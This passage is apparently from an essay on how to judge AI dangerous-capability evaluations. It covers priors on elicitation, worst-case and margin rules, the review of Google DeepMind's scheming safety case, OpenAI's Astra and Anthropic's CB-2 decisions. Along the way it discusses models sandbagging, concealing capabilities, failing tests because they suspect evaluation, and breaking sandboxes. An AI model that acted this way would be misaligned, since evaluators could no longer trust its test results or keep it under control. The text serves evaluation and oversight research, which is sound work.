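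Averaging uses everything the evaluator believes and produces one probability that can be used directly in the decision rule. It also lets the developer compare releasing the model with paying for another test. But the weights are as untestable as the assumptions, and evaluators who choose different weights may never agree. A developer keen to release the model could also adjust the weights after seeing the results, so it should fix them beforehand.

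Another approach is to take the worst case over a stated set of priors. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version in a study of how regulators can deter non-compliant AI providers. A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, so it contains every mixture of its members. Someone who uses a credal set accepts a gamble only if the expected gain is at least zero under every distribution in the set.

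Releasing the model is a gamble of this kind. Any mixture of the three assumptions gives a posterior between the lowest and the highest of the three, so the evaluator only needs to check the rows of the table. The highest posterior is 3.6%, so the developer should not release the model.

This approach doesn't require anyone to agree on weights, and a critic can see which assumptions the evaluator considered. But the result depends on which assumptions are in the set. If one of them is that the method is certainly blind to the capability, the worst case stays at 10% however many attempts fail, and testing is pointless. The worst case in the table is 0.53% if the set leaves out blind spots, and the developer can then proceed.

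The worst-case rule can also reject both options. The worst case for delay is the lowest posterior, 0.13%, at which delay would probably be unnecessary and do more harm than good. Someone therefore has to set a default. A regulator would presumably choose delay, and in cases like this one the default determines the decision.

A safety margin avoids probabilities. The evaluator raises the measured score by a set amount and compares the result with the danger threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50%. For the model that solves 20% of the cyber tasks, dividing the score by 0.4 gives 50%, so the model would reach the threshold.

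Anyone can check such a rule, and a developer can commit to it before testing. The margin can also allow for methods people discover after release. The Frontier Model Forum lists "buffer room for technique improvement" among good practices, along with treating results as valid for a limited time. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro uses a similar margin. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, if a model stays below an "alert threshold", DeepMind assumes models it develops before the next regular test won't reach the dangerous level either.

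But using a margin still means assuming a minimum value for e. Dividing the score by 0.4 assumes that elicitation revealed at least 40% of the capability, and three of the seven published ratios collected earlier were lower. If the margin is a fixed number of percentage points, that minimum changes with the score. Adding 20 points assumes an e of at least 0.5 when the score is 20%, and at least 0.75 when it is 60%.

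If every attempt fails, dividing the observed success rate by 0.4 still gives zero, so the evaluator needs to divide the upper confidence limit instead. After 20 independent failures, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 13.9%, and dividing that by 0.4 gives 35%. No adjustment of this kind accounts for the possibility that the elicitation method could never have succeeded.

For a release decision, taking the worst case over a short published set seems the best of the three methods, because outsiders can dispute what is in the set without reconstructing anyone's beliefs. Averaging is better for choosing the next test, because being too cautious about every option doesn't help to choose between them. Margins suit models that score far below the threshold, for which a full analysis would waste effort.

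### What a report must contain

A reader who disagrees with an evaluator's prior should be able to substitute another and redo the calculation. For that, a report needs to give:

- every elicitation method, with its tools, fine-tuning, token budget and staff time, and the attackers whose resources the evaluator meant to match
- the number of attempts and successes with each method, what counted as one trial (as Kaur's template also asks), and how many trials were independent
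- the results on positive and negative controls, and the reasons for expecting them to transfer to the model
- the prior for e, when the evaluator chose it, and the evidence behind it
- the blind-spot probability, including the chance that several methods share a blind spot or that the model is concealing the capability
- the prior for the capability, and the posteriors under rival priors for e

In the running case, this takes little more than the table above and a note that the evaluator ran no control. A reader who thinks a 10% blind-spot probability is more realistic can then calculate a posterior of 1.6% and conclude that the developer should have delayed.

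In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. Developers could withhold details that would point malicious actors to new threats. Third-party experts would review the justifications for these assumptions, and development should not continue if the experts found them inadequate.

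That is stricter than the decision rule, which allows a developer to proceed on a doubtful assumption if the possible harm is small enough. Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how anyone could justify assuming full elicitation when the concern is a model acting on its own, so a regulator who applied the proposal literally might have to stop frontier development now. They would probably accept this, but someone who doesn't could keep the publication requirement and drop the automatic halt, since publishing the assumptions is useful whatever the regulator does.

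Attaching numbers to the assumptions is difficult. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tried it on a fragment of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. The fragment was an argument that a model lacked the ability to help with cyberattacks, and it had seven components. If the components were independent and all necessary, 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each. By the same arithmetic, 99% confidence in the whole would require about 99.86% in each.

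These figures measure confidence that the argument holds, not that the model is safe. In the running case, confidence in an argument that depended on the method not being blind could be no more than 70% under the third assumption. Yet the capability had a 96.4% chance of being absent, mainly because the prior probability of absence was already 90%. A report that gives a "confidence" should therefore specify whether it refers to the argument or to the model's safety.

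Barrett and colleagues also suggest that language models could estimate the component probabilities, replacing the experts in a Delphi exercise (a structured way of pooling experts' estimates). This would make the estimates easier to reproduce, though not necessarily more accurate.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. According to the company, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on tests of each, so the company concluded that it lacked at least one of them.

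Six external reviewers spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the argument. For each claim, they compared how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. They judged that the tests moderately confirmed the narrow claim that the model didn't reliably show the tested behaviours, but only weakly confirmed the claim that matters for safety, that the model lacked the abilities it would need in deployment. A model with those abilities might also have failed the tests, because they covered few situations and because tools, memory and accumulated context could help it more in deployment.

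The tests provided less evidence than their number suggested. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness followed one pattern, in which the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the claim.

As a rough example, suppose a model with the capability had a 50% chance of passing each distinct test, and the prior probability of the capability was 10%. Eleven independent failures would lower that probability to 0.005%, but three would lower it only to 1.4%. If wrongly proceeding is 100 times as bad as wrongly delaying, the developer should proceed in the first case and delay in the second.

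Google DeepMind listed poor elicitation and sandbagging among the possible flaws in its argument. But the reviewers found that it gave no reason for ruling out sandbagging, no technique for countering it, and no analysis of how the conclusion would change if it had occurred. They also saw a circularity, since a model aware enough to scheme might use that awareness to fail the tests for it.

Such an analysis can be short. If a capable model had a 20% chance of sandbagging on all the tests, the posterior in the example would be 3.2% after three distinct tests and 2.2% after eleven. Finding evidence against sandbagging would then strengthen the argument more than making the tests more varied.

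The reviewers reported verbal categories instead of numbers because they thought the probabilities would be highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right things and whether the results carried over to deployment. They said the exercise helped them examine the evidence but its outputs were "not directly useful". Even so, a few calculations under stated assumptions, like the ones above, can show which doubt affects the decision most.

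The reviewers doubt black-box testing partly because they apply a very demanding standard. Systems that could cause severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion. An evaluator with a uniform prior for e would need about 111 million failed attempts to bring the posterior odds that low in the running case, and couldn't do it at all if the blind-spot probability were above nine in a billion. But the reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to approve a deployment or had published it as exploratory research, for which the standard would be too high.

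### How OpenAI handled Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to act on a capability that it had not finished measuring. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

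Without waiting for a firm answer, OpenAI restricted the model's network and tool access, strengthened protection of its weights, monitored its reasoning for risky actions, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" is too weak a test, because no evaluator can rule out a capability while e might be zero. OpenAI gave no probability, but it based its statement on Astra's strong performance in preliminary evaluations. The statement is therefore a precedent for acting on high scores before the evidence is complete. It doesn't show what OpenAI would do about a low score when elicitation might have been weak.

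The decision rule supports taking low-cost precautions early. Suppose a temporary restriction costs a tenth as much as a full delay and prevents the same harm. If the cost ratio is 100 for the delay, it is 1,000 for the restriction, so a developer should impose the restriction whenever the odds are above 1 to 1,000. All three posteriors in the running case exceed that threshold, including the 0.13%. Evaluators who disagree about elicitation may therefore still agree on a precaution if it costs little enough.

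By 18 August, OpenAI had "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that it did. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of exploits for known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a second benchmark from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than the previous model, and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the process. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a web file.

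OpenAI could settle the question in under four weeks because Astra succeeded, and a success can be interpreted without a prior for e. If Astra had failed the later tests, the company would have had to argue that its elicitation was strong enough for the failures to be evidence that the model lacked the capability. The published benchmark results also apply to a version with special access for defensive work. The default version would score differently, so readers need to know which version was tested.

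### Anthropic's judgements below the threshold

Anthropic has recently had to defend the opposite conclusion, that its models fall short of a threshold. Its second level for chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, is for models that can functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, the company placed the model below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". A reader can't use that phrase in a decision rule because it doesn't give a probability. It might mean a 2% or a 30% chance that the model has reached CB-2. At a cost ratio of 100, either would justify delay, whereas a 0.5% chance would not.

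Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 based the same conclusion largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. This is reasonable evidence about the difference between the two models. But the comparison would look the same if Anthropic had under-elicited both by the same amount, so the uncertainty in the judgement about Mythos 5.1 also applies to the one about Opus 5.5.

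Anthropic released the latest models on 9 November, with *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes the system card's account of a trial in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biological projects. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again decided the model had not reached CB-2.

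The teams also had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model's capability. These look like what METR calls spurious failures. Anthropic was right to disclose them, but readers also need an estimate of how much higher the teams would have scored without them. The most direct way to get one would be to repair the tools and rerun the test.

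thezvi agrees with the CB-2 decision but asks what score would have changed it, and doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump. Without a threshold fixed beforehand, nobody can say how large a safety margin the model had.

He objects more strongly to Anthropic's decision on automated AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, though the estimate was for a different internal model with fairly similar abilities. In September, Anthropic had justified its judgement on Opus 5.5 partly by saying that it saw no sustained twofold acceleration. If the threshold is a factor of two, a developer that acts on METR's best estimate would pass the model, but one that acts on the top of its range would not.

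Mythos 5.2 is also harder to test. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release, and that the new models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model linked internal signs of this suspicion to a concrete choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

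Without that information, the 43% could mean very different things for a capability test. Suppose, for illustration, that the figure carried over from behavioural audits to the running case, and that e would be 0.2 for an unsuspecting model. If suspicion had no effect on performance, 20 failures would lower the probability that the model has the capability to 0.13%. If suspicion made the model fail a random 43% of attempts, e would fall to 0.114 and the probability would be 0.98%, just low enough to proceed at a cost ratio of 100. If suspicion arose on every attempt at the dangerous task and always made the model fail, the probability would stay at 10%.
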